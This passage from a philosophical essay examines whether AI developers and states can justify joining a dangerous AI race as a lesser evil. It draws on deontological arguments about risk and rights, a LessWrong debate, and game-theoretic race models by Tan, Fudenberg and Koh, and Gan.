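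But the appeal to integrity concerns George and leaves out the people whom the weapons might kill. A chemist who liked the work would endanger them just as much without losing any integrity. A right against risk imposition avoids this problem because it belongs to the potential victims and does not depend on the chemist's feelings. A moderate who accepts that right would ask how much less harm George would do. Suppose the zealous man would complete ten dangerous experiments a year and George six. George would impose the danger of six to avert the danger of ten, a ratio of about 1.7. If he could get away with completing only one every five years, the ratio would be 50.

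A safety-minded AI developer can argue, much as George could, that although it dislikes the danger, the work will continue without it and the people who would do it instead are less careful. But George's laboratory has only one post, which either he or the zealous man will fill. A new AI company adds its research to the total, because its rival keeps its own staff and computers. If George opened his own laboratory, the two men would complete sixteen experiments a year between them, and George would do good only if he slowed the other man by more than six experiments a year.

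George can also reduce the danger by working slowly, whereas a company that hopes to improve the industry by leading it has to work fast. If George could keep his post only by outperforming the zealous man, the older chemist would have no reason to prefer him.

### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover examined excuses like the older chemist's in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He separated the claim that someone else would do the same thing from the claim that one's contribution is too small to matter. To challenge the second claim, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. Each bandit claims to have done no harm because no villager would notice the loss of one bean,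 but the villagers go hungry again.

Glover held that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even if no one could perceive his effect on any one bowl. An engineer at a large AI company cannot dismiss her contribution as tiny either. If 5,000 employees together impose a 5% chance of extinction, each employee's equal share is 80,000 expected deaths.

Glover, who reasoned mainly from consequences, gave more weight to the claim that someone else would do it anyway. But he wanted people to count the side effects before relying on it, because one person's taking part may make it easier for others to do the same, and the effect can spiral. When refusing really would change nothing, he was suspicious of people who refused only to keep their own hands clean.

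His approach is less helpful on rights. A developer that counts all the side effects knows whether joining makes matters worse, but the people it endangers can demand more of it than not making matters worse. The idea of shared responsibility also fits poorly with cases of replacement. If another bandit is ready to replace each one who stays at home, every bandit can truthfully say that his own absence would have saved nobody's lunch. To explain what he did wrong, we have to look at what he did to the villagers, or at what the bandits did together.

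### Has the norm already broken down?

Some people who worry about AI want to help the least irresponsible company win the race, while others campaign for a pause or a ban. Some of the campaigners suspect that supporting any company in the race crosses a "deontological bar", their term for a constraint. In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (not Larry Alexander, the critic of thresholds) looks for a test of such bars. He starts from the rule that nobody should assassinate an elected leader, even a very bad one, because far more people believe they can foresee a good result than really can, so everyone does better if nobody acts on that belief.

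Acting only on rules that everyone could follow would require Ukraine to abolish its army, so Scott Alexander tries the rule "don't be the first to break a norm that generally works". That rule lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let him spread misinformation on his blog for a good cause, since plenty of people online already do. He settles on forbidding acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless the norm has broken down and following it would mean cooperating while your enemy defects. The exception covers Ukraine, which would be at its enemies' mercy without an army, but not a blogger, who only loses some readers by being honest. Alexander admits that he can't say how many lost readers would justify lying, and doubts that there is such a number, so he faces Ellis's puzzle about thresholds.

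Scott Alexander thinks little remains of a norm against supporting AI companies, which already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He also sees no other group that is holding back and that supporters of the more responsible companies would be betraying. But he notices that the same reasoning would justify becoming a concentration camp guard who could get away with being 90% as brutal as the average, an example from an online poll. He still tentatively concludes that supporters of AI companies are not crossing a deontological bar.

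The guard is a problem for the rule about norms that generally work, but not for Scott Alexander's final version, because someone who turns down the job is not at the other guards' mercy, any more than an honest blogger is at the mercy of dishonest ones. Under that version, a state might still compare itself to Ukraine if a hostile rival were building powerful AI. A company would find the comparison harder. If Anthropic's founders had never started it, they would have faced the same danger from OpenAI as everybody else. They could say that humanity would have been worse off, but that argument relies on the claim that Anthropic lowers the total danger, and the broken norm adds nothing to it.

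The guard owes his restraint to the prisoners, and the cruelty of other guards does not take away their rights. A moderate can explain why he should refuse without appealing to norms, since he would inflict nine units of suffering to avert ten, a ratio of 1.1. If he could take the post and spare nearly everyone, a moderate might approve, and so would most people. Scott Alexander illustrates the AI dispute with one company whose product has a 90% chance of ending the world and another whose product has an 80% chance of taking it over. Even if the second company completely replaced the first, and the two outcomes were equally bad, its ratio would be about the same as the guard's.

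### Does it depend on what the developer believes?

One reply to Scott Alexander is that a bar of this kind must depend on the beliefs of the person it applies to. On this view, working for an AI company is wrong only for someone who thinks the company is fairly likely to cause great harm. A bar that depended on the actual probability of harm would really be consequentialism. A critic who thinks an engineer has misjudged the danger should say so, instead of accusing the engineer of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share the critic's beliefs.

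This is good advice about accusations but a poor account of what people may do. A developer who admits that AI could kill everyone would be barred from going ahead, while one who had never considered the possibility would not. Someone who fires a gun at a neighbour, wrongly believing it is empty, has still endangered the neighbour. His belief affects how much we blame him, but he should have checked, just as Tenenbaum's hosts should find out what their guest eats. A developer should also check its belief that a worse rival would take its place, however sincere that belief is.

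### An argument on LessWrong

In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Samin urged Anthropic's employees to stop making its models more capable. He took no strong view on alignment work there, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In the discussion that followed, a commenter named Ben, who helps run the forum, argued that it is wrong to build a "doomsday machine" even if a rival is building one too. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He said that a person you decline to murder stays alive, but if a company declines to race, another may build the same thing and everyone may die anyway.

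Ben answered that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to work. Nanda instead compared a careful developer to a surgeon performing a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. Ben replied that surgeons need the patient's consent.

Ben's example of murdering Bob is a good answer to the view that an act needs no justification if someone else would do it anyway. But the example contains no lesser evil, because nothing suggests that your attempt would stop the others. If it would, and your shot had a 1% chance of killing Bob while theirs had a 90% chance, Bob might well want you to fire. Nanda's surgeon is in that position and may even operate without consent if the patient is unconscious, but most of the people an AI developer endangers are awake and could object.

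Nanda also said that he supports mutual nuclear disarmament but does not want any country to disarm alone. Ben said that disarming alone might be right if he believed nuclear winter seriously threatened human survival. Ben would, however, call a developer's conduct only morally murky if it loudly announced that it was building a potential doomsday machine and lobbied hard for the government to shut down the whole industry, itself included. Nanda took this as a concession that good enough reasons can justify building, which left them "just arguing over price". Another participant thought the announcement was more like asking for consent, because it gives society a chance to say no. If that is its purpose, it only partly succeeds, since a government may fail to act for reasons unrelated to whether its citizens agree. Nanda raised much the same doubt.

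Someone else in the discussion imagined an employee who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) and at 30% if another company does. Even if Anthropic's success meant that nobody else would build it, the ratio of the risk averted to the risk imposed would be only 2. Someone replied that others might build it anyway. If they did, and the two dangers were independent, the total risk would be about 40%, higher than the 30% if Anthropic had stayed out.

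### A policy that not everyone will follow

Carlsmith considers an argument that Anthropic should withdraw from the AI race regardless of what its withdrawal alone would cause. The argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Some decision theorists think that when participants in such a dilemma reason alike, each should choose as though choosing for all of them. By that reasoning, Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow, which is to stop.

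Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will go ahead regardless of what anyone else does. Their decisions are not connected to Anthropic's in the way the argument requires, so Anthropic would not in effect be choosing for them. He mentions that under a different theory, Anthropic might have to follow the policy those developers would adopt if they had better views, but he finds that less natural.

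Carlsmith is probably right that Anthropic cannot choose on behalf of a reckless developer, but it might still be choosing for the other careful ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer will go ahead whatever happens and that three careful developers all reason as Carlsmith does. If the three stay out, the total risk is 20%. If two of them join, the extra competition raises it to 24%, and if the third also joins, it falls to 23%. Each careful developer, seeing the other two in the race, correctly concludes that joining lowers the risk by one percentage point. Yet together they have raised it from 20% to 23%, and the fact that the reckless developer would have gone ahead anyway does not excuse them for that increase.

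Whether the real race looks like this depends on how many developers would stop if Anthropic's reasoning led it to stop. Karnofsky has remarked that some of them want to go fast, so there may be few. But one commenter on Samin's post guessed that if just Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped, advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later.

Carlsmith's reply also does not address the objection from rights. If people have a claim not to be endangered by Anthropic, they have it whether or not Anthropic's choice is linked to anyone else's.

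### Founding a company, working for one and funding one

People who found an AI company have the weakest claim to be in George's position, because they create the jobs that others then take. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a forum post, accuses Anthropic's founders of starting a competitor that brought advanced AI closer by more than any other actions could offset. It adds that people who joined later are probably not its target. A commenter under Samin's post took nearly the opposite view, calling Anthropic "just the middleman" on the grounds that investors would have kept funding AI research without it, so the founders could decide only how much of that money went through a more careful company. If that were true, founding Anthropic would have been rather like taking George's job. But the argument assumes that total investment in AI is fixed, whereas a promising new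 company can attract money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

An engineer who joins an existing company is closer to George, since someone else would often take the post. Another commenter on LessWrong observed that breakthroughs have often come from a handful of people whose approach was unpopular until it worked. If so, the researchers who advance AI the most are also the hardest to replace, and they have the weakest claim that someone else would do the work anyway. Safety researchers have less to justify if their own work makes AI safer, and they do not need to point to a worse replacement. Carlsmith thinks that some of them act rightly even at companies that do more harm than good, though he admits that employees should by default expect to strengthen whatever their employer is doing. Ben compared such employees to officials in a party that commits genocide, who share the responsibility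 even if they only did paperwork.

Investors and customers have less control than George, who could at least work slowly, because the company decides what to do with their money. If other people would have bought the same shares at the same price, an investor who buys them adds little to the danger but does nothing to reduce it either. To call the investment a lesser evil, the investor would have to show that the money went to a careful company instead of a careless one, or that it brought some influence over the company's behavior. A customer with a monthly subscription could hardly claim such influence, but might choose the more careful company.

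## Can the rights of those endangered by a rival justify endangering everyone?

A reckless rival also endangers everyone whom a careful developer would endanger, and they have a right against that risk too. A developer or government can therefore argue that it faces a conflict of rights. If it builds, it infringes people's right not to be endangered by its own AI, but if it stays out, a rival will infringe their rights more seriously. Since somebody will infringe their rights either way, it concludes that it may choose the smaller infringement.

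This conclusion depends on confusing the right not to be endangered with a claim to be protected. Each person can respect the right by refraining from endangering others, whereas a claim to be protected requires somebody to act against a danger from another source. If the developer stays out and the rival releases a dangerous system, the rival infringes everyone's right not to be endangered, while the developer has at most failed to protect them. So the developer's duty not to endanger people conflicts only with whatever duty it has to protect them.

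Most deontologists think the duty not to endanger people is stricter than the duty to protect them from danger, just as they rank the duty not to harm above the duty to help. On a common view, people have a right that everyone else refrain from harming them, but no right that everyone else come to their aid. If the two claims had equal weight, a surgeon could justify killing one patient to save two others. There are also limits on the means of protection people can claim. A bodyguard owes his client a great deal, but the client cannot demand that he use a passer-by as a shield.

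A government resembles the bodyguard more than a company does, because protecting its citizens is part of its job. It might add that it would wrong them by failing to protect them, so racing only reduces the wrongs it commits. Johnson (2019) examines similar reasoning in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, and points out that the agent-relativity of constraints does not settle whether you may kill one person to prevent *yourself* from killing five. Suppose you have planted a bomb near five people, regret it, and can now stop it only by killing a sixth. Johnson rejects the view that you may kill the sixth to minimise your own violations, and makes constraints relative to a time as well as to an agent. *Consequentializing Constraints* describes Nozick's constraints as likewise binding even someone who aims to minimise her own infringements.

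If they are right, a government cannot justify racing just by arguing that it would itself wrong people by failing to protect them. A company also cannot justify a dangerous new model by saying that it will help contain the company's earlier ones. So for a moderate, appealing to conflicting rights adds little to an ordinary lesser-evil justification.

### When everyone's own risk falls

The passer-by and the surgeon's victim lose their lives for the benefit of others. In an AI race, a developer may endanger the same people it protects. In the earlier worked example, joining the race cut the risk of extinction from 18% to 15%, and so cut each person's risk of dying that way by the same amount. Anyone who believed those figures and wanted to survive would have a reason to accept the developer's participation in advance. The developer could then say that it was not sacrificing anyone for anyone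 else.

The philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk's principle of Ex-Ante Pareto supports this argument. It says that you should not choose an option if another available option would give everyone affected a better prospect, judged *ex ante*, or before anyone knows the outcome. The developer's ratio of risk averted to risk imposed was only 1.6, too low for most moderates, but this principle has no threshold, so any improvement in everyone's prospects is enough. The principle even makes it wrong to stay out if joining is the only alternative.

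Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, also argues that you should do what is best in expectation for everybody, even where a constraint seems to forbid it. He and Kowalczyk both discuss versions of a case about suitcases, which the blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* sets out. Three people are each inside a suitcase. One suitcase is on a footbridge, and the other two are on the railway track below, where a train is about to hit them. You can push the suitcase off the footbridge, which will kill the person inside but stop the train. You don't know who is in which suitcase, so each person has a two-in-three chance of dying if you do nothing and a one-in-three chance if you push.

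Most deontologists would forbid pushing someone off the footbridge if you could see who it was. Hare's argument for pushing the suitcase divides the act into steps that each affect one person. Suppose a second track has its own train and footbridge, and three suitcases of sand in the same positions. Button A swaps A with the sand in the matching position, then topples whatever is on the second footbridge, which stops the second train. A now dies only if A was on the footbridge, so A's risk falls from two in three to one in three. Nothing changes for B or C, so it seems right to press the button.

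Buttons B and C do the same for the other two people. After you press all three, everyone is on the second track, the person on the footbridge falls, and the other two survive. The result is the same as if you had pushed the suitcase, but you reached it by helping one person at a time.

A deontologist who still refuses to push must explain which button it was wrong to press. Pressing one button is better than pressing none because it helps A, pressing two is better than pressing one because it helps B, and pressing three is better than pressing two because it helps C. But the deontologist has to say that pressing none is better than pressing three, which makes the ranking circular.

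The blog post adds a medical example. Ten patients are in a coma, and nine of them have a fatal disease, but nobody knows which nine. A medicine would cure those nine and kill the tenth. Few people would want the doctor to withhold it, since it lowers each patient's risk of death from 90% to 10%.

### Whether prior prospects should decide

Accepting the push because it improves everyone's prospects also has problems. Suppose the suitcase is so heavy that pushing it takes an hour, and after half an hour you will see who is inside. At first, pushing is in everyone's interest. Halfway through, you see that B is inside, and pushing is now plainly worse for B. If you then have to stop, you will have traumatised B and saved nobody. You would also have a strong reason not to look. The post suggests that you might even have a reason to blind yourself, which nobody could take seriously as moral advice.

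Hare imagines that you see a red ear sticking out of a crack in the suitcase. You now know something about the person inside, but it is hard to believe that seeing an ear could make the push wrong, or to say how much more you would have to see to make it wrong.

You could avoid stopping halfway by sticking to the plan that was in everyone's interest when you made it, but then a plan made long enough ago could justify almost any killing. Before people know who will be on the footbridge and who will be on the track, they can all expect to gain from a policy of killing one to save two. A deontologist who chose on the basis of that expected gain would have to commit to acting as a consequentialist in such cases, and would no longer have a constraint against killing in them.

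In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) gives prior prospects a more limited role. He adapts a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, in which a government can avert a disaster in two ways. In one, Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, will lose his leg. The other will release dust over 40 million Californians and kill exactly one of them, who has a genetic predisposition that makes the dust fatal. As far as anyone knows, each Californian's risk is one in 40 million. But Steuwer argues that the person with the predisposition faces certain death and can object to it in full, even though nobody can identify that person. If a genuinely random wheel would pick the victim instead, nobody would face certain death in advance, and Steuwer would permit the government to choose the option that kills a Californian.

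By the same reasoning, the person in the suitcase on the footbridge could object to a certain death, even though you don't know who they are. In the medical example, the patient without the disease could object too, which makes Steuwer's approach harder to accept there.

If the developer's AI killed everyone, there would be no hidden victim of this kind, because nobody would have died to save someone else. Investigation might reveal that the developer's system was more dangerous than the rival's, which would be bad news for everybody and give the developer a reason to stop, but it would not reveal one person whom the developer was sacrificing for the rest. A company that makes the race argument can therefore appeal to everyone's prior advantage more plausibly than someone who pushes the suitcase can.

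Even in that version, some people may be worse off. Suppose a rival working alone would need fifteen years to build dangerous AI, and competition cuts this to five. A 90-year-old woman would probably have died before the rival finished, so joining the race may raise her risk from almost nothing to as much as 15%. A smaller catastrophe could also have hidden victims. If an AI system helped cause a pandemic that killed only people with a certain gene, those people could make the same objection as Steuwer's Californian.

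### Why a reason to accept is not consent

Even if joining would improve everyone's prospects, people have not consented to it. Consent is something a person does, and it changes what others may do to that person. A homeowner may have an excellent reason to accept a generous offer, but the buyer cannot move in just because the owner ought to have accepted. People may also refuse for bad reasons, as patients sometimes refuse operations that would probably save them. Or they may agree only on certain conditions, such as that the developer publish its safety tests and stop if its rival stops. A developer that merely imagines their agreement has to meet only the conditions it sets for itself.

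A reason for people to accept the risk can answer the complaint that the developer is sacrificing some of them for the benefit of others, but not the complaint that it made a decision about their lives without asking them. The second complaint has force when people are awake to answer, as with Nanda's surgeon, but little when the patients are in a coma. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, one reader objected that such cases never happen in the real world, partly because they require knowing people's situation in detail while having no way to communicate with them.

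Requiring actual consent from every person on Earth would lead to what Hansson calls a society of stalemates, which is a good reason not to require it. Hypothetical acceptance may then help to justify a risk, but only if the facts support it. If someone has good grounds to think that the developer would raise the total risk from 18% to 21% by joining, she has no reason to accept this, and the developer cannot give her one by citing its own estimate.

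### People who gain nothing

The state version of the race argument has a further problem, because the benefits and the dangers may fall on different people. Suppose a state fears domination by a rival. Racing would make domination less likely, but it would also make extinction more likely for everyone.

| Risk | If the state stays out | If the state races |
|---|---|---|
| Domination of the racing state's citizens | 10% | 2% |
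| Extinction, for the racing state's citizens | 4% | 7% |
| Extinction, for people elsewhere | 4% | 7% |

Whether the citizens gain depends on how bad domination would be. Let *w* be its badness as a fraction of the badness of extinction, and treat the two as separate outcomes. A citizen's expected loss is 0.10*w* + 0.04 if the state stays out and 0.02*w* + 0.07 if it races. Racing is better for the citizen when 0.08*w* is greater than 0.03, so *w* must be above 0.375. If domination is half as bad as extinction, racing lowers the expected loss from 0.09 to 0.08, which gives the citizens a reason to accept the race, though the gain is small.

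People elsewhere have no such reason. Their risk of extinction rises from 4% to 7%, and they get nothing in return, whatever the value of *w*. Hare's method of helping one person at a time cannot justify this either, because nobody acting in the interest of one of them would press a button that raised that person's risk.

The state also cannot answer the outsiders by pointing to its citizens' gains. Contractualists hold that people should act on principles that everyone could accept. Fried (2015) explains in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that traditional versions based on consent require unanimous hypothetical agreement, which in principle rules out adding up costs and benefits across people. A large gain for the citizens would therefore not cancel even a small loss for the outsiders.

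The state could return to an ordinary lesser-evil justification, which allows some people to be put at risk for others if the benefit is large enough. But the benefit is too small for a state with 340 million citizens, roughly the population of the United States, in a world of eight billion. Even if domination is as bad as extinction, racing improves each citizen's prospects by 5 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 17 million lives. It adds 3 points to the risk for everyone else, or about 230 million expected deaths. A consequentialist who used these figures would tell the state not to race, and a moderate, who gives extra weight to harm that the state causes, would object even more strongly. The benefit would equal the harm only if the state protected three billion people.

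A defender might object that the example makes the outsiders' position too simple. If the rival could use superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to dominate the whole world, people elsewhere would also gain from stopping it. This objection has some force, but many of them might expect the racing state to dominate them if it won, and they would then benefit only to the extent that its rule was better than the rival's. The rival's own citizens are outsiders too, and they already live under the government that the racing state fears.

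Even the racing state's citizens may gain less than the table suggests. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Suppose racing brings a 5% chance of a domestic dictatorship as bad as foreign rule. The citizens' total risk of domination then falls only from 10% to 7%, while their risk of extinction still rises by 3 points. Racing would be worth it for them only if domination were worse than extinction.

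### Is domination as bad as extinction?

Domination might be almost as bad as extinction if it were total and permanent. The political writer Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, and Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable because such AI would give a regime enormous powers of coercion and manipulation. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials who might refuse their orders. A regime that used obedient machines instead might never face a mutiny or a successful uprising. If it lasted as long as humanity did, it would prevent almost every better future, much as extinction would. It could also make life worse than death for the people it tortured.

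Many people have also risked their lives to avoid being ruled by others, and governments have risked many other people's lives for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. This is evidence that officials may fear domination as much as extinction, though it doesn't show that they are right to.

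But people can have good lives under a bad government. Billions of people live under authoritarian rule today, and few of them would accept a large chance of everyone's death to end it. A dominated people may eventually win back its freedom, or its rulers may become less harsh, whereas nobody can recover from extinction. A citizen who cares about her grandchildren has to count their lives as well as her own, which makes extinction worse and lowers *w*. Domination also might not last. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think that espionage would soon eliminate any advantage the leading state had.

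The word "domination" covers many outcomes, from having to accept an unfavourable treaty to living under permanent surveillance and terror. An unfavourable treaty could not be more than 0.375 times as bad as extinction, but permanent terror plausibly could be, and is perhaps worse than extinction. A government that says it faces a 10% risk of domination must therefore say which kind it means. If most of that 10% is the risk of losing influence or trade, the government cannot multiply the whole figure by the badness of a permanent police state.

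Even if the comparison favours racing for most citizens, it may not for all. Someone who would rather die than live under a foreign dictator may risk her own life to resist one. Her neighbour may prefer to live and hope that the regime falls, but an official who races imposes the risk on both of them. The official also imposes it on people abroad whom the rival would never have ruled, and who would be no freer if the race succeeded.

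## Does racing reduce the danger it is meant to avert?

The examples so far used invented probabilities, and with different ones the race argument fails even without considering rights or thresholds. Whether a worse actor would build the AI and whether taking part lowers the total danger are factual questions, but nobody can test them by running the race both with and without a careful developer. The evidence instead comes from economic models, an experiment, the developers' records and what outsiders can find out about their rivals.

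### Why racing can look like the only rational choice

The simplest model of the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use it in *Against racing to AGI* to set out a view they reject, that a state should try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its competitors. Two states each choose whether to race. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 because it can dominate the other, which gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither raced.

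Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the payoffs in three steps. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

| Payoffs to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
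| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first step is based on five ways advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems might seize power, or a small group might use obedient AI to do so. A state might start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first. Repeated disruption might end in social collapse, or people might gradually hand control to machines. Making AI do what its developers intend would directly address only the first danger. The others require laws, treaties and institutions, and a race leaves less time to build them. The second step is based on doubt that a small lead would let anyone dominate a rival, especially one that can steal the leading model or sabotage the project. In the third step, cooperation makes mutual restraint more valuable.

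Racing is still the dominant choice after the first step. After the second, it is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Only the third step produces a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Even then, a state that is certain its rival will race gets a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what such a state should do, partly because extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would make the payoff of 1 too high. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races may convince its rival to race too.

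Their case therefore depends heavily on denying the replacement claim. Both their case and the view they attack concern national self-interest, and a state that races only to dominate its rival has no lesser-evil justification.

### When the size of the catastrophe makes no difference

One might expect both sides to stop if the danger were great enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not stop if the catastrophe would hurt both of them equally. In this model, two players can each deploy AGI, and the game ends when one does. Let *a* be the chance that the system is safe, *V* its value to whoever deploys it, *I* the cost of the investment and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

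- for the player that deploys, *a* × *V* − (1 − *a*) × *D* − *I*
- for the other player, −(1 − *a*) × *D*.

The term containing *D* is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying is better than letting the rival deploy whenever *V* is greater than *I* / *a*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the system costs 1, has an 80% chance of being safe, and is worth 10 to the player that deploys it if it is safe, while each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The player that deploys expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and the other expects −20. Both would be better off at zero if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than let the other do so. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −33 and −40, and deploying would still be better by 7 than letting the other player deploy.

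Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the values of *V* at which a player deploys even though it expects to lose by deploying. In this example the region runs from 1.25 to 26.25. A player without a rival would wait until the system was worth more than 26.25, and a planner who counted the harm to both players would wait until it was worth more than 51.25. A worse catastrophe raises both of these thresholds but leaves the lower bound at 1.25, so the region widens. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. There the harm of war counts only against striking, so fear of war does deter.

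*D* cancels out only if we assume that when one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. If there is any doubt about that, *D* affects the choice again. Suppose the chance that the rival deploys is 90%. When *D* is 100, a player that waits expects −18 instead of −20, and deploying is still better. When *D* is 350, both choices have an expected payoff of −63, and above that waiting is better. Tan's result therefore cannot support the replacement claim, because the model assumes that claim. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Players in that model choose before a race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing.

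Tan also considers a player that believes its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. The player expects that deploying first would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, which makes deploying more attractive by 10 when *D* is 100. Tan calls this increase a "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the people who fear AI most have the strongest incentive to race.

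The player makes the world safer by going first if it is right about both systems and its rival would otherwise deploy. Tan calls the situation a trap because every player can believe this about itself. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, have all defended their companies in roughly these terms, and they cannot all be right about one another. Systems in Tan's model also become safer with time, so a player that hurries to beat a careless rival deploys a more dangerous system than it could have. Even a player with accurate beliefs averts 20 points of risk by imposing 10, and this ratio of 2 is too low for a moderate who requires 5.

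### Models in which danger slows the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach almost the opposite result to Tan's. In their model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI, while the level of capability that counts as safe rises at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm passes that level, a disaster that would hit both firms becomes possible, and it grows more likely the further the firm goes past the level. The firms race for ever if the risk is low, but if it is high, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would gain by changing its strategy. In a middle range, both racing and a slower pace can be equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

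These firms choose their speed over time and can respond to each other, whereas Tan's players only compare deploying now with letting a rival deploy. Which model fits better depends on how near the end of the race is and how much the competitors can see of each other. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines the second factor. In its model, the danger comes from developing the technology further, so firms that stop face no new danger and keep earning from what they have already built. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they do not race for ever. If they can observe each other only very poorly, a firm that stops cannot count on the other to notice in time and do the same, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

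This gives some support to a developer with secretive rivals, and in Fudenberg and Koh's later model a slower pace is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems for a while. But the developer would then have a reason to let its rivals see how far it has got and whether it has slowed down. If it keeps its progress secret, it helps create the conditions it cites to justify racing.

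*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. Each government either pauses completely or races at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, weighing the advantage of winning against the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence. The paper concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But the risk can deter only governments that believe in it. A company that thinks AI is basically safe will behave like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, even if it is wrong. This possibility supports the replacement claim better than Tan's argument does, because some developers do seem to think the danger is small.

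### What one more developer adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most direct test of whether taking part in the race lowers the total danger. In a model from November, three equally careful companies pass through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. If all three use half, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates. He also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

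A slower takeoff gives safety research more time. Each company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard (the danger accumulated over the whole period) enough to offset the company's loss. Gan divides the pressure to race into three parts.

- **Discounting.** The company values a reward 0.25% less if it comes a month later. With no other pressure, it would accept any month of delay that reduced the hazard by at least 0.25%.
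- **Shared hazard.** A catastrophe would ruin all three companies, but each controls only a third of the hazard. By slowing down alone it gets only a third of the reduction that all three would achieve together, so the required reduction triples to 0.75%.
- **The contest.** Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the market. Gan multiplies the number of rivals (2) by the effect of a month's head start on the odds (7.5%) and by the winner's share of the industry's value (50%), which adds another 7.5 points.

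A racing company therefore refuses any month of delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept any month of delay that reduces it by more than 0.25%.

| Gan's scenario | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
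| Three companies, no reward for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is most of the drop to 6%. But if he first makes each company count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33% while the contest continues, and removing the contest accounts only for the rest of the drop. On average over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the drop. In the version that starts from a 25% risk, it accounts for 44%.

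These results weaken the race argument. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule by itself, the other two also slow a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Anthropic, by contrast, says that a lone pause could make the world less safe. The reduction is only 27% of what the rule would achieve, but it is still large. Adding a company to the model makes matters worse.

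A defender can object that Gan's companies are equally careful, whereas the argument concerns a developer that is safer than the others. But in Gan's model, even a perfectly safe developer slightly increases the danger by racing, because it makes its rivals hurry. If one of the three companies builds a perfectly safe system and races at the same speed as before, the other two have the same incentives and still produce two-thirds of the original hazard. By Gan's formula, that means a 60% chance of catastrophe, compared with 57% if the safe company had held back.

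This happens because winning does not stop anyone in Gan's model. The companies that come second and third keep building and create as much danger as before. In Tan's model the first deployment ends the game, and in the earlier worked comparison whoever finished second built nothing dangerous. Much of the race argument depends on whether the losers would really stop. A developer that expects its success to avert a rival's catastrophe has to explain how winning would stop the rival from causing one. Its AI might help defend against the rival's, or governments might step in once they saw what the technology could do, but selling a safer product would not be enough.

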